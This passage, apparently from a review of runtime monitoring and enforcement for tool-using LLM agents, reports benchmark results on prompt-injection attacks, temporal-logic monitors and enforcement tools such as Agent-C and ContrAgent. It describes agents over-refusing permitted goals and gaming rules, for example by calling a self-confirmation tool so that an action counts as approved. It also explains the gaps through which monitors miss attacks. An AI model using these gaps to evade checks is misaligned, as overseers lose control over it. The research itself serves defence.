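| New names for the tools | 39 | 0.65, 0.77 | 23%, 62% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.56, 0.78 | 13%, 57% |

Accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5 points on the patterns left out of training. The gain remained when the tools were renamed, for example when one was called cross_reference, so the model had not just memorised names. On the full benchmark, whose tasks are longer than the training tasks, the untrained model often looped and averaged 50 calls, while the trained model averaged 9.

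Some of these transfer results come from small samples. The 38-point gain is a rise from 3 correct answers to 18. The developers consider their strongest evidence of a general skill to be the one benchmark template that shares only basic tools and structure with the training tasks. Accuracy on that template rose from 13% to 47%, but over only 30 runs. They trained only one model. The reward also included the answer and the reference trace, so the gains cannot be credited to the temporal score alone.

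Training also reduced accuracy on some tasks. On a small nested-loop task, it fell from six out of seven to one out of seven. The developers suggest that the original model had passed by producing very short traces, without ever carrying out the inner loop. This could explain its high compliance, but not why six of its answers were correct. The trained model still solved no tasks from the benchmark's hardest template, which combines nested loops with branching.

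Training a model to raise its score can also teach it to satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. The developers point out that compliance, correctness and similarity rose together, which is some evidence against this. But the tests used the same kinds of rule as the training, so they would not reveal bad habits that no rule covers. Rewarding similarity to a single reference trace also discourages other valid ways of doing a task.

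### Answers with and without evidence

The question about the requests library belongs to a separate study of whether agents base their answers on what they have read. The study tested three models with two prompts on 160 questions about 16 Python projects, and produced 1,917 traces. An answer counts as grounded if every file path, function and identifier in it appears in a file the agent opened. Seeing a name in a directory listing is not enough. The table shows the share of runs in each category under the ordinary prompt.

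| Model | Correct, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 49.7% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Neither of the larger models gave any answer that was both correct and grounded. The developers think these models were recalling the projects from training. Accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, which fits this explanation. One of the paper's tables reverses these groups, but its labels appear to be swapped, because the group with 52% contains 300 runs, which matches the study's five popular libraries at 60 runs each.

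However, an ungrounded answer does not always come from memory. In one run, an agent opened a long file, read it in five parts and wrote a detailed answer. Of the 76 names in that answer, 53 appeared in what it had read. The other 23 did not, so the whole answer counted as ungrounded. The rule therefore penalises long answers. A grounded answer can also be wrong, for instance if the agent opens a file and names it as the location of a function that is actually somewhere else.

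A stricter prompt required the agents to use only what they had read and to say "I don't know" if they could not find the answer. More answers were then grounded, but mostly because a refusal names no files or functions and so automatically counts as grounded. Refusals made up 92% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71% of those from Gemma-4-31B.

The developers compared the rule with a language-model judge that read the same traces. The two agreed on 77.6% of them, only slightly more than the roughly 75% expected from random verdicts with the same acceptance rates (6.4% for the judge and 20.9% for the rule). These figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so most of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule. This contradicts the developers' conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

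### Rules without a reference trace

Real tasks seldom come with a reference trace, so *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives checks from written manuals. For example, suppose a procurement manual says that items in stock must come from the warehouse. If a task concerns a monitor that is in stock, any run that creates a purchase order fails.

A language model writes the checks for each task and separately writes a formal model of the procedure, which specifies when each tool may be used and what it changes. An SMT solver then searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the formal model give different results. Each mismatch points to an error in one or the other, and a language model proposes a repair. The final benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tasks. The solver would not detect a misreading of the manual that affected both the checks and the formal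 model, but Anand and colleagues found no such case when they inspected the tasks that had passed.

A check can be lenient even when the two versions agree. One published check requires the agent to look up the inventory before some call that assigns a warehouse worker. On its own, it accepts a run that assigns a worker, looks up the inventory and then assigns a worker again, although the first assignment came too early. AgentLTL's Before would reject this run because it compares the first occurrence of each call.

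The failures also differed from those in AgentLTL's benchmark. Across six models, 76% of 10,895 failed checks involved a required call that never happened, including ordering checks in which one of the tools was never called. A single missing call can fail several checks. These failures were probably common partly because the agents had to find the relevant rules in manuals of up to 16,644 words and choose among as many as 148 tools, whereas AgentLTL's prompts spell out the procedure. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn take rules from another existing text, the agent's own prompt and system instructions.

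Developers can also write a few rules by hand. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) does this for a demonstration system with a weather agent, a greeting agent and a farewell agent. Under one rule, after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call must produce a greeting and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles broke no rules, but some of the ten runs with a small Llama model in the greeting and farewell roles did. Rules like these are useful as a regression test when a developer changes the model, because they do not depend on the wording of the replies.

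*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 properties intended for any system in which a host agent divides a request into sub-tasks and passes them to tools or other agents. Sixteen apply to the host and 14 to the life of a sub-task. One requires every request to receive a response eventually, and another allows a sub-task to start only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. The paper states the properties over an abstract model and does not check a running system against them.

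Some of the properties cannot be checked on a recorded run. For example, one requires that a state in which the host replies always be reachable. Checking this requires a model of the system, because a single trace doesn't show what else could have happened. The properties are also too general to detect the memory shortcut. If the host's plan never included a search for evidence, the run could satisfy all of them.

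General properties also have to be compatible with one another. Suppose one sub-task fails permanently and another cannot start until the first is complete. The second will never start, but Allegrini and colleagues require every sub-task in the plan to start eventually, and they forbid the host to reply until all of them have started. The host can then never reply, which violates the requirement that every request receive a response. No system can satisfy the whole list in such a run unless the host can make a new plan.

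## Recorded agent attacks replayed through a temporal-logic monitor

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (November 2026), Nikolaos Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on thousands of recorded runs. Each rule requires an approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or operating a device. The rules are meant for any agent that uses tools, unlike AgentLTL's, which describe the correct procedure for one task. Allegrini and colleagues also stated general properties for agents, but did not check them on any system.

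The recordings come from three public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. Its agents work in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, and the published runs include labels for whether each attack succeeded. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge has 571 labelled records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe.

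Because these runs had already been recorded, the researchers did not need to run an agent or a language model. They converted each recording into a list of events and passed it to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. The results therefore show which runs break a rule, but not how an agent would have reacted to being blocked.

### Rules about data and elapsed time

MonPoly checks rules written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which extends LTL in two ways. The first is that events can carry data and a rule can cover every value of that data. The rule for deletions is

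G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a)).

"ONCE p" holds if p holds now or held at some earlier position. The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent does something destructive to an object a, an approval for a has already occurred. Plain LTL would need a separate copy of the rule for each object, as it did for the files in the invoice example.

The second extension allows time limits on operators. If the log counts hours, ONCE[0,24] covers only the last 24 hours. One rule in the study allows an agent to export data only if the user has consented within that time. In the test log, the user consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flags only the export at hour 48, although all three export calls are identical. Another rule allows at most two operations of a device in any six hours. When the agent operates the device at hours 0, 2 and 5,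 MonPoly flags the third operation.

Rules about the past suit a monitor well because the log already contains all the relevant evidence when the risky call occurs. But time limits make monitoring harder. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that an operator with a time limit requires the monitor to store a set of time points whose size can vary.

*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) recommends MonPoly for rules that refer to both past and future events, but notes that it rejects some formulas as not monitorable, for reasons that can be hard to find. One possible reason is that MonPoly has to list every value that violates a rule, and there may be infinitely many. For example, it can list the objects that the agent deleted without approval, but not all the objects that nobody has approved.

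### Two chains from STAC

Chain 395 in STAC has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The first two only read data, so the conversion drops them. The other two become approval(395) and destructive(395). The approval comes first, so MonPoly reports no violation. Chain 0 produces only export(0), and MonPoly reports a violation because the log contains no approval.

Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the verdict on chain 395 is a miss. The agent itself called `confirm_for_deletion`, and the conversion counted this as an approval because of the tool's name. The converted log doesn't record whether a person agreed to anything. It also doesn't record what the approval covered, because `a` is the chain's number in this test, not the object being deleted. One approval of anything therefore permits every later action in the chain. The approval rule for the invoice agent had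 the same weakness.

### Detection and false alarms

The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o without any defence. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 runs that included one. The table shows how often at least one of the five rules was broken. For STAC, it includes only violations at the final, harmful call.

| Recordings | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
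| AgentDojo, benign runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The sample of benign AgentDojo runs is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Results also varied between models. Across the 22 sets of undefended AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs.

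The rules raise too many false alarms to be used for automatic blocking. Suppose one run in 100 contains a successful attack. Among 10,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and 2,900 of the 9,900 benign runs, so about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review, but at that ratio the reviewers would spend most of their time on benign runs.

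The problem is clearest in banking, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs (19 out of 24), because a banking agent's ordinary work includes making payments. In the travel setting, where agents rarely move money or send data out, the rules flagged only 11.1% of benign runs but also only 16.5% of successful attacks.

Another reason for the low detection rate on R-Judge is that most of its unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, which a monitor can't detect from the order of tool calls. About 29% of the STAC attacks also depend on the content of text.

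In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call, which might have left time to intervene. In another 17.7%, the first violation was the harmful call itself. The early warnings typically came one call before the harmful one. Some may have been accidental, because an attacked run also includes the user's own task, and a legitimate payment in that task breaks the same rule as a fraudulent one. In STAC, only 57 of the 483 chains produced an early warning.

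Faulty monitoring software is unlikely to explain these results, because two other monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu is an independent program that uses a different method. But all three read the same converted log, so their agreement does not show that the conversion was correct.

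DejaVu could check the STAC rule because that rule has no time limit. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison on another agent task, in which DejaVu could check only the untimed part of the rules.

### Recordings without approvals

The main finding of Kekatos and colleagues is that the recordings contain very few approvals. Their search of tool names found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, and found approvals in only six STAC chains and two R-Judge records. Without approvals, every risky action breaks a rule that requires earlier approval, so a simple list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts as the temporal rule.

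None of the three benchmarks records real timestamps either, so the researchers could not use them to test rules with time limits. They wrote the logs for the consent and device examples themselves, so those examples show what MFOTL can express but not how often agents break such rules in practice.

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve a proposed action. STAC chains average 2.6 user messages each. When the researchers also searched the text of these messages, they found permission before the harmful step in only three chains.

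For comparison, they examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks that requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Users sent about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of the runs contained explicit permission before a change. This shows that approvals can appear in recordings if the task gives the user a chance to approve.

The approval rules might still raise many false alarms on such data. In τ-bench, 88.7% of runs include a call that changes something, and the search found no permission in about two in five of those runs. The benchmark contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

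### Rules tied to a payee or recipient

Some AgentDojo recordings contain useful history, such as the accounts a customer has dealt with before. For example, a legitimate banking run and an attacked one can contain the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the agent sends the money to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions, while in the attacked run it sends the money to an account that appears only in an email. A rule against unapproved payments flags both runs, but a rule against payments to unknown payees flags only the attacked run.

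The researchers tested this payee rule on the banking runs and a similar rule for email recipients on the office runs:

| Setting and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office, any export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms in banking and lost only about 12% of the detections. This sample has few benign runs, but the improvement also appears in the larger sample of all the models in AgentDojo, where the narrower rules cleared 75 of 700 benign banking runs and 37 of 1,376 benign office runs.

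Kekatos and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these reductions, but the test adds little because the narrower rules can only remove alarms. A better measure is the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which rose from 1.8 to 2.9 in banking and from 2.8 to 3.6 in the office setting.

The gain is smaller when all five kinds of rule run together, because many benign runs break one of the other rules. Across the four settings and all the models, the two narrower rules reduced false alarms from 29.0% to 24.2% of benign runs, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%. The payee rule would still flag a legitimate first payment to a new supplier.

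Data also matters outside banking. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five general rules catches this, but a rule that forbids permanent access without earlier consent does. That rule allows the same call if the log records the owner's earlier consent.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea before the agent acts. Its program reads the agent's plan, a short Python script, and labels each value by its origin. A rule can then forbid a payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels, so the program may also reject some safe plans.

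All rules of this kind depend on the recorded history, so any part of it that an outsider can write into must be authenticated.

### What a trace must record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in an agent's trace have twelve fields. The examples below describe a hypothetical payment by the invoice agent.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 March, 14:05 |
| actor | invoice agent |
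| tool | send_money |
| action | payment |
| object | invoice 118 |
| recipient | the supplier's account |
| source | supplier directory |
| approval_id | the manager's approval of invoice 118 |
| session_id | the run in which the payment occurs |
| state_before | invoice unpaid |
| state_after | invoice paid |
| trust_domain | the company's own records |

With these fields, a monitor could require each payment to have its own approval, given by the right person within the last day. The three benchmarks record the tool and the action, but the recipient is identifiable in only 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC chains. They lack the timestamp, the approval, the session, the two states and the trust domain. The program that runs the agent could record all of these at each call with little overhead. An approval field will not help, though, if the user never has a chance to approve.

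Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, argues that a monitor should not treat a system with several agents as if it produced a single sequential log. For example, a manager's approval may have an earlier timestamp than a payment even though the approval had not yet reached the paying agent. The payment would still satisfy a rule that compares only timestamps. To detect this, a monitor would need a trace that also records which earlier events had reached each agent.

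### Errors in labelling events

A monitor checks events converted from the raw recording, so an error in the conversion can make its verdict wrong. Kekatos and colleagues labelled tool calls by searching for keywords in the tools' names, which caused two kinds of mistake.

One approval keyword, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack counted as approvals. Each one stopped the rules from firing for the rest of its run, because ONCE stays true after a single match. The other mistake was the keyword "transaction", which made lookups of past transactions count as financial actions. The researchers corrected both after seeing the first results. Detection on AgentDojo then rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

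Kekatos and colleagues also labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the corrected keywords gave the same label for 47 of them. Replacing the keyword labels with the hand-made ones raised detection to 79.9% and false alarms to 43.9%, which lowered the ratio of detections to false alarms from 2.4 to 1.8. By that ratio, the keywords made the method look better, although Kekatos and colleagues take the higher detection rate as a sign that the keywords did not overstate its performance. The result fits their main finding that better recognition of risky actions flags more attacks but also more ordinary work, because the rules have no approvals to tell the two apart.

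Labelling is harder when the evidence is in ordinary language. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a monitor would have to recognise approvals in what users write. According to *SoK*, TemporalGuard, a system by Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled, converts the messages in a conversation into true-or-false propositions and then checks rules about the past. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar system with propositions about the history of a conversation, such as whether an aim the user stated earlier is still active.

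Labels can also be too broad. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), the label for "write" actions covers some of the agent's replies as well as its tool calls. A rule that forbids writes before a check would therefore apply to some messages that change nothing.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) prove in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that their monitor never gives a wrong "satisfied" or "violated" verdict if the labeller misses no relevant proposition and adds no false one. Over a long run, even a fairly accurate labeller is likely to fail this condition. If it wrongly detects an approval in 1% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in 100 messages is 63%. Under a rule that uses ONCE, everything after the first false approval counts as approved.

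To limit the effect of imperfect labels, one version of their monitor restarts after each definite verdict. The researchers also compared two ways of using a language model to find violations in agents' logs. In one, the model only labels each step and the monitor checks the rules. In the other, the model reads the whole log and judges it directly. Small models used as labellers did at least as well as much larger models used as judges. The judges were less accurate when the relevant events were further apart or there were more rules to check.

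The comparison may slightly favour the monitor, because the reference verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels, while the judges received the rules in English. Any difference in meaning between an English rule and its formula would have counted against the judges.

Another proposal is to let the monitor work with uncertain beliefs. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each true-or-false proposition with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a statement and s against it, the usual formulas are

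belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Three observations for and one against give a belief of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.33. Thirty for and ten against give a belief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.05, so the monitor can distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence for the same conclusion.

To check "always" or "eventually", the monitor combines the beliefs from successive steps and compares the result with a threshold. Whoever writes the rule has to choose how to combine them, and this choice can change the verdict. In one example, an agent's belief that its situation is safe drops briefly and then recovers. "Always safe" holds under two methods of combining the beliefs but is violated under a third.

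Tolerating a brief drop makes sense if a sensor has misread the scene. It would be dangerous for a payment rule, where one unapproved transfer is a violation even if the transfers before and after it were approved. Herd and colleagues tested the method only on artificial sequences of beliefs, so its effect on real labelling errors is unknown.

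## Temporal rules enforced while an agent runs

A monitor that reads recorded runs can only report violations. Agent-C, the program described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each tool call before it runs and allows it only if the run can still satisfy the rules. Kamath and colleagues tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy.

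The retail policy requires the agent to identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one task, Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera from order #W8855135. The agent ran this task with DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to judge each call against the policy. The agent still looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details without identifying her.

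### From a policy sentence to a solver query

Agent-C's rule language has five basic forms. Before and After require one call to precede or follow another, Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order, Forall restricts every call to a tool, and Exists requires a call to occur. The identification rule, which uses Before, permits get_order_details only after a call to find_user_id_by_email that found a user, and only if that user owns the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies.

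Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic, which can refer to every position in a trace and the data there:

for every position t, if toolₜ = get_order_details, then there is an earlier position s with toolₛ = find_user_id_by_email, outputₛ ≠ "user not found" and outputₛ = owner(orderₜ).

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the SMT solver Z3 equations that fix the calls so far, along with the translated rules. Z3 determines whether any complete run satisfies both. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, every continuation breaks a rule, which corresponds to a monitor's verdict of "false". Requiring every continuation to comply would be too strict, because an agent could nearly always break a rule later.

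*VIGIL* (2026) describes another program that makes one solver query per decision. It points out that on a finite recorded trace, a safety rule can be written as a formula without "for every" or "there is". After three calls, for example, "there is an earlier position" means position 1, 2 or 3.

The table shows how the rule applies to a run like Sofia Li's, with a hypothetical request for someone else's order at the end.

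| Proposed call | Evidence in the trace | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order #W8855135 | no identification | rejected |
| Find the user by Sofia's email | none needed | allowed, returns her user ID |
| Look up order #W8855135 | her ID matches the owner | allowed |
| Look up another customer's order | her ID does not match the owner | rejected |

In one test with a similar request, a customer identified herself correctly and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, let the agent try to look up the order. Agent-C rejected the lookup, and the agent eventually passed the case to a human.

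### What follows a rejection

If the language model has open weights, Agent-C discards only the rejected call and samples another, with a penalty to discourage the same violation. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of the retail tasks when Agent-C resampled only the call and 36.5% when it resent the prompt. Resampling only the call also discarded fewer tokens, an average of 18 per use of the model compared with 257.

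Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a compliant run, so it also rejects the call if Z3 times out. After a set number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the agent's history and continues. When the model writes a final answer instead of a call, Z3 checks whether the run may end there. If a required call is still missing, the run finishes in the error state.

### The compliance theorem

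Every run that reaches the safe end state satisfies the rules. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. A trace counts as compliant so far if at least one continuation of it satisfies the rules.

The empty trace is compliant unless the rules contradict each other, in which case no run can reach the safe end state. A permitted call preserves compliance because Z3 has found a compliant continuation that includes it. An error message also preserves compliance, because no rule refers to it.

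The published argument has a gap in the remaining step, recording a tool's result. Kamath and colleagues reason that a new result cannot affect compliance because rules refer only to the results of earlier calls. But suppose the agent must close every refund case it opens, may close one only after a supervisor check has returned "approved", and may request only one check per run. Z3 allows the agent to open a case and request the check, because the result might be "approved". If the result is "refused", the agent can no longer comply, even though Z3 allowed every call.

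The theorem still holds because Z3 checks the complete trace, including all its results, before a run can end safely. If the complete run satisfies the rules, the rest of the run is a compliant continuation of every earlier part. But the agent in the example can finish only in the error state.

### What the theorem assumes

The rules must express what the policy means. Kamath and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy and a worked example. With Qwen3-8B on ordinary retail tasks, the generated rules gave the same results as the hand-written ones, and the researchers consider both versions correct. As printed, however, the generated rule for reading a customer's details requires only that some earlier email search succeeded, while the hand-written rule also requires the details to belong to the customer found. Under the generated rule,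 an agent could identify one customer and read another's record.

The generated rule also contains six extra conditions joined by "or". Each condition holds automatically if the agent never calls the tool it names, so together they can restrict only runs that use all six tools. Tasks with honest customers would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

Every action must also pass through the checker. A tool that can run arbitrary commands could bypass rules about other tools. The rules also don't cover the agent's written replies, so once the agent has legitimately looked up an order, the theorem doesn't limit what it writes about that order.

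Enforcement is reliable only if the tools and database queries return correct results and no other process changes the data. For instance, a rule that permits cancelling only pending orders can fail if a warehouse ships the order between the check and the cancellation call.

Even a truthful record may not show that the agent did what the policy intends. The identification rule accepts any email address that leads to the order's owner, even if an impostor supplied it. For confirmations, the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent itself calls to record that the customer has agreed. An agent could satisfy the rule by calling this tool without asking the customer, just as confirm_for_deletion counted as an approval in the replayed attacks.

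Compliance also does not require useful work, because an agent that makes no calls satisfies every Before and Forall rule.

### Results on customer-service tasks

The ordinary test set has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, which the researchers ran three times. They counted a task as completed only if the run also followed the policy.

| Agent | Retail, compliant | Retail, completed | Airline, compliant | Airline, completed |
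|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
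| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

Agent-C completed more tasks than the unaided agent in every comparison, but AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Part of the gain over unaided agents comes from counting a run as a failure if it reached the right result by breaking a rule. The gains were small for the two commercial models, which already followed the retail policy in more than 90% of runs.

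The paper's abstract gives lower compliance for the unaided commercial models, 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5, because its figures include 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer tries to obtain something the policy forbids. Unaided Claude carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail cases (5 of 17), and GPT-5 in 3.9%. No agent did so with Agent-C. The harm score is the more independent test because the researchers listed the harmful calls for each task by hand. Thirty-four tasks are too few on their own to show that the rate is near zero, so confidence in the result depends mainly on the theorem and its assumptions.

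The checks slow agents down. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds alone, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. The smaller Qwen models took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long with Agent-C as they did alone.

### Contracts, counters and assumptions

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent also checks calls before they run, but without a solver query for each one. After each event, it rewrites every rule into the obligation that remains, so the time a check takes does not grow with the length of the run. In replayed AgentDojo runs, a check took 0.16 milliseconds.

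ContrAgent is faster than Agent-C but can detect violations later. It reports a violation when a remaining obligation simplifies to "false", which may happen some steps after the violation became inevitable. It also checks each rule separately during a run, so it can miss that two rules can no longer both be satisfied. Agent-C's query covers all the rules at once.

ContrAgent's rules can include arithmetic on amounts and running totals. In one example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If approval has been given but the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. A limit on each refund would still let the agent pay $40 three times, but a limit on the running total can block the second payment. ContrAgent keeps these numbers outside the automaton, so the automaton doesn't need a separate state for every possible total. Agent-C's rules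 can also compare numbers, but its language has no built-in running totals.

Each rule is a contract made up of an assumption, which describes what the environment must provide, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must do in return. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, the report attributes the failure to the environment, not the agent.

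This separation helps with diagnosis, but once the assumption has failed, the guarantee logically no longer binds the agent, so a faulty service could leave refunds unrestricted. ContrAgent can withhold a result that violates an assumption before the agent reads it, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The procedure permits the goal in some tasks and forbids it in others.

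| Method | Permitted goals completed | Forbidden goals blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting was greatest for long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the agent with ContrAgent completed all of the permitted goals, while the prompted agent completed 18% because it refused too often.

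On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked only 0.8% of ordinary tasks. The general approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed had far more false alarms, but ContrAgent had the advantage of contracts that used each task's reference solution to determine which payees and recipients were legitimate. A deployed agent would not have that solution.

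### Why "eventually" rules need more than blocking

A monitor can block the step that would violate a safety rule, but no particular step violates an "eventually" rule, such as the one about closing files.

Research on enforcement makes the same distinction. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) traces it to Fred Schneider's truncation automata, monitors that can only stop a run and therefore enforce only safety properties. Edit automata can also suppress and insert actions, which lets them enforce some liveness properties. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), these include properties that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions until the last one makes the series valid, then release them together. Holding actions back is rarely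 practical for a language-model agent, which usually needs the result of one call to choose the next.

A deadline makes an obligation easier to enforce if it is counted in calls. If an agent must close a file within ten calls and has not done so after nine, the monitor can reject every call except the one that closes it, so the agent cannot make a tenth call that breaks the rule. The agent may still stop with the file open. A deadline in minutes is harder to enforce because time passes even when the monitor blocks calls. To guarantee that the file gets closed, the system has to close it itself. This works for actions that need no judgement and reliably succeed, but not for an obligation such as finding a suitable flight.

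Programs that enforce rules on agents mostly let the agent choose its actions and try to steer it. If a rule requires a particular tool on the next step, ContrAgent rejects any other call. If a rule has no deadline, ContrAgent lists the unmet obligation when the session ends, gives the agent a chance to fulfil it, and records a failure if the agent doesn't.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that guides the agent throughout the run. In one example, a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train first, the program rejects the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check with the right cities filled in. The requested booking counts as an open duty, so the program does not let the agent finish until a booking has succeeded or the agent has reached a limit on calls.

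The program works out this advice by treating the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It marks the calls that lead unavoidably to a violation and those that make progress on an open duty. This kind of analysis could identify the danger in the refund case above before the agent opened it, because the environment could return "refused".

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. On 47 tasks based on operations manuals, Gemma 4 did so for 51% of tasks on its own, 62% with AgentSpec, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR. The standard errors are about 7 percentage points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec is uncertain. MENTOR's benefit depended on the model. On retail tasks, it raised the rate from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

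### Unforeseen harms and blocked work

One objection to rule-based enforcement is that it stops only the harms somebody anticipated, and ContrAgent's results support this. When Xiao and colleagues replayed its SOPBench contracts on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential source of misread events raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to missing rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test of the same model. In AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, so no rule about tool calls could have stopped them.

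A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one because it gives false assurance. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck in the field. They cite a benchmark in which language models translated planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were almost always grammatical, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

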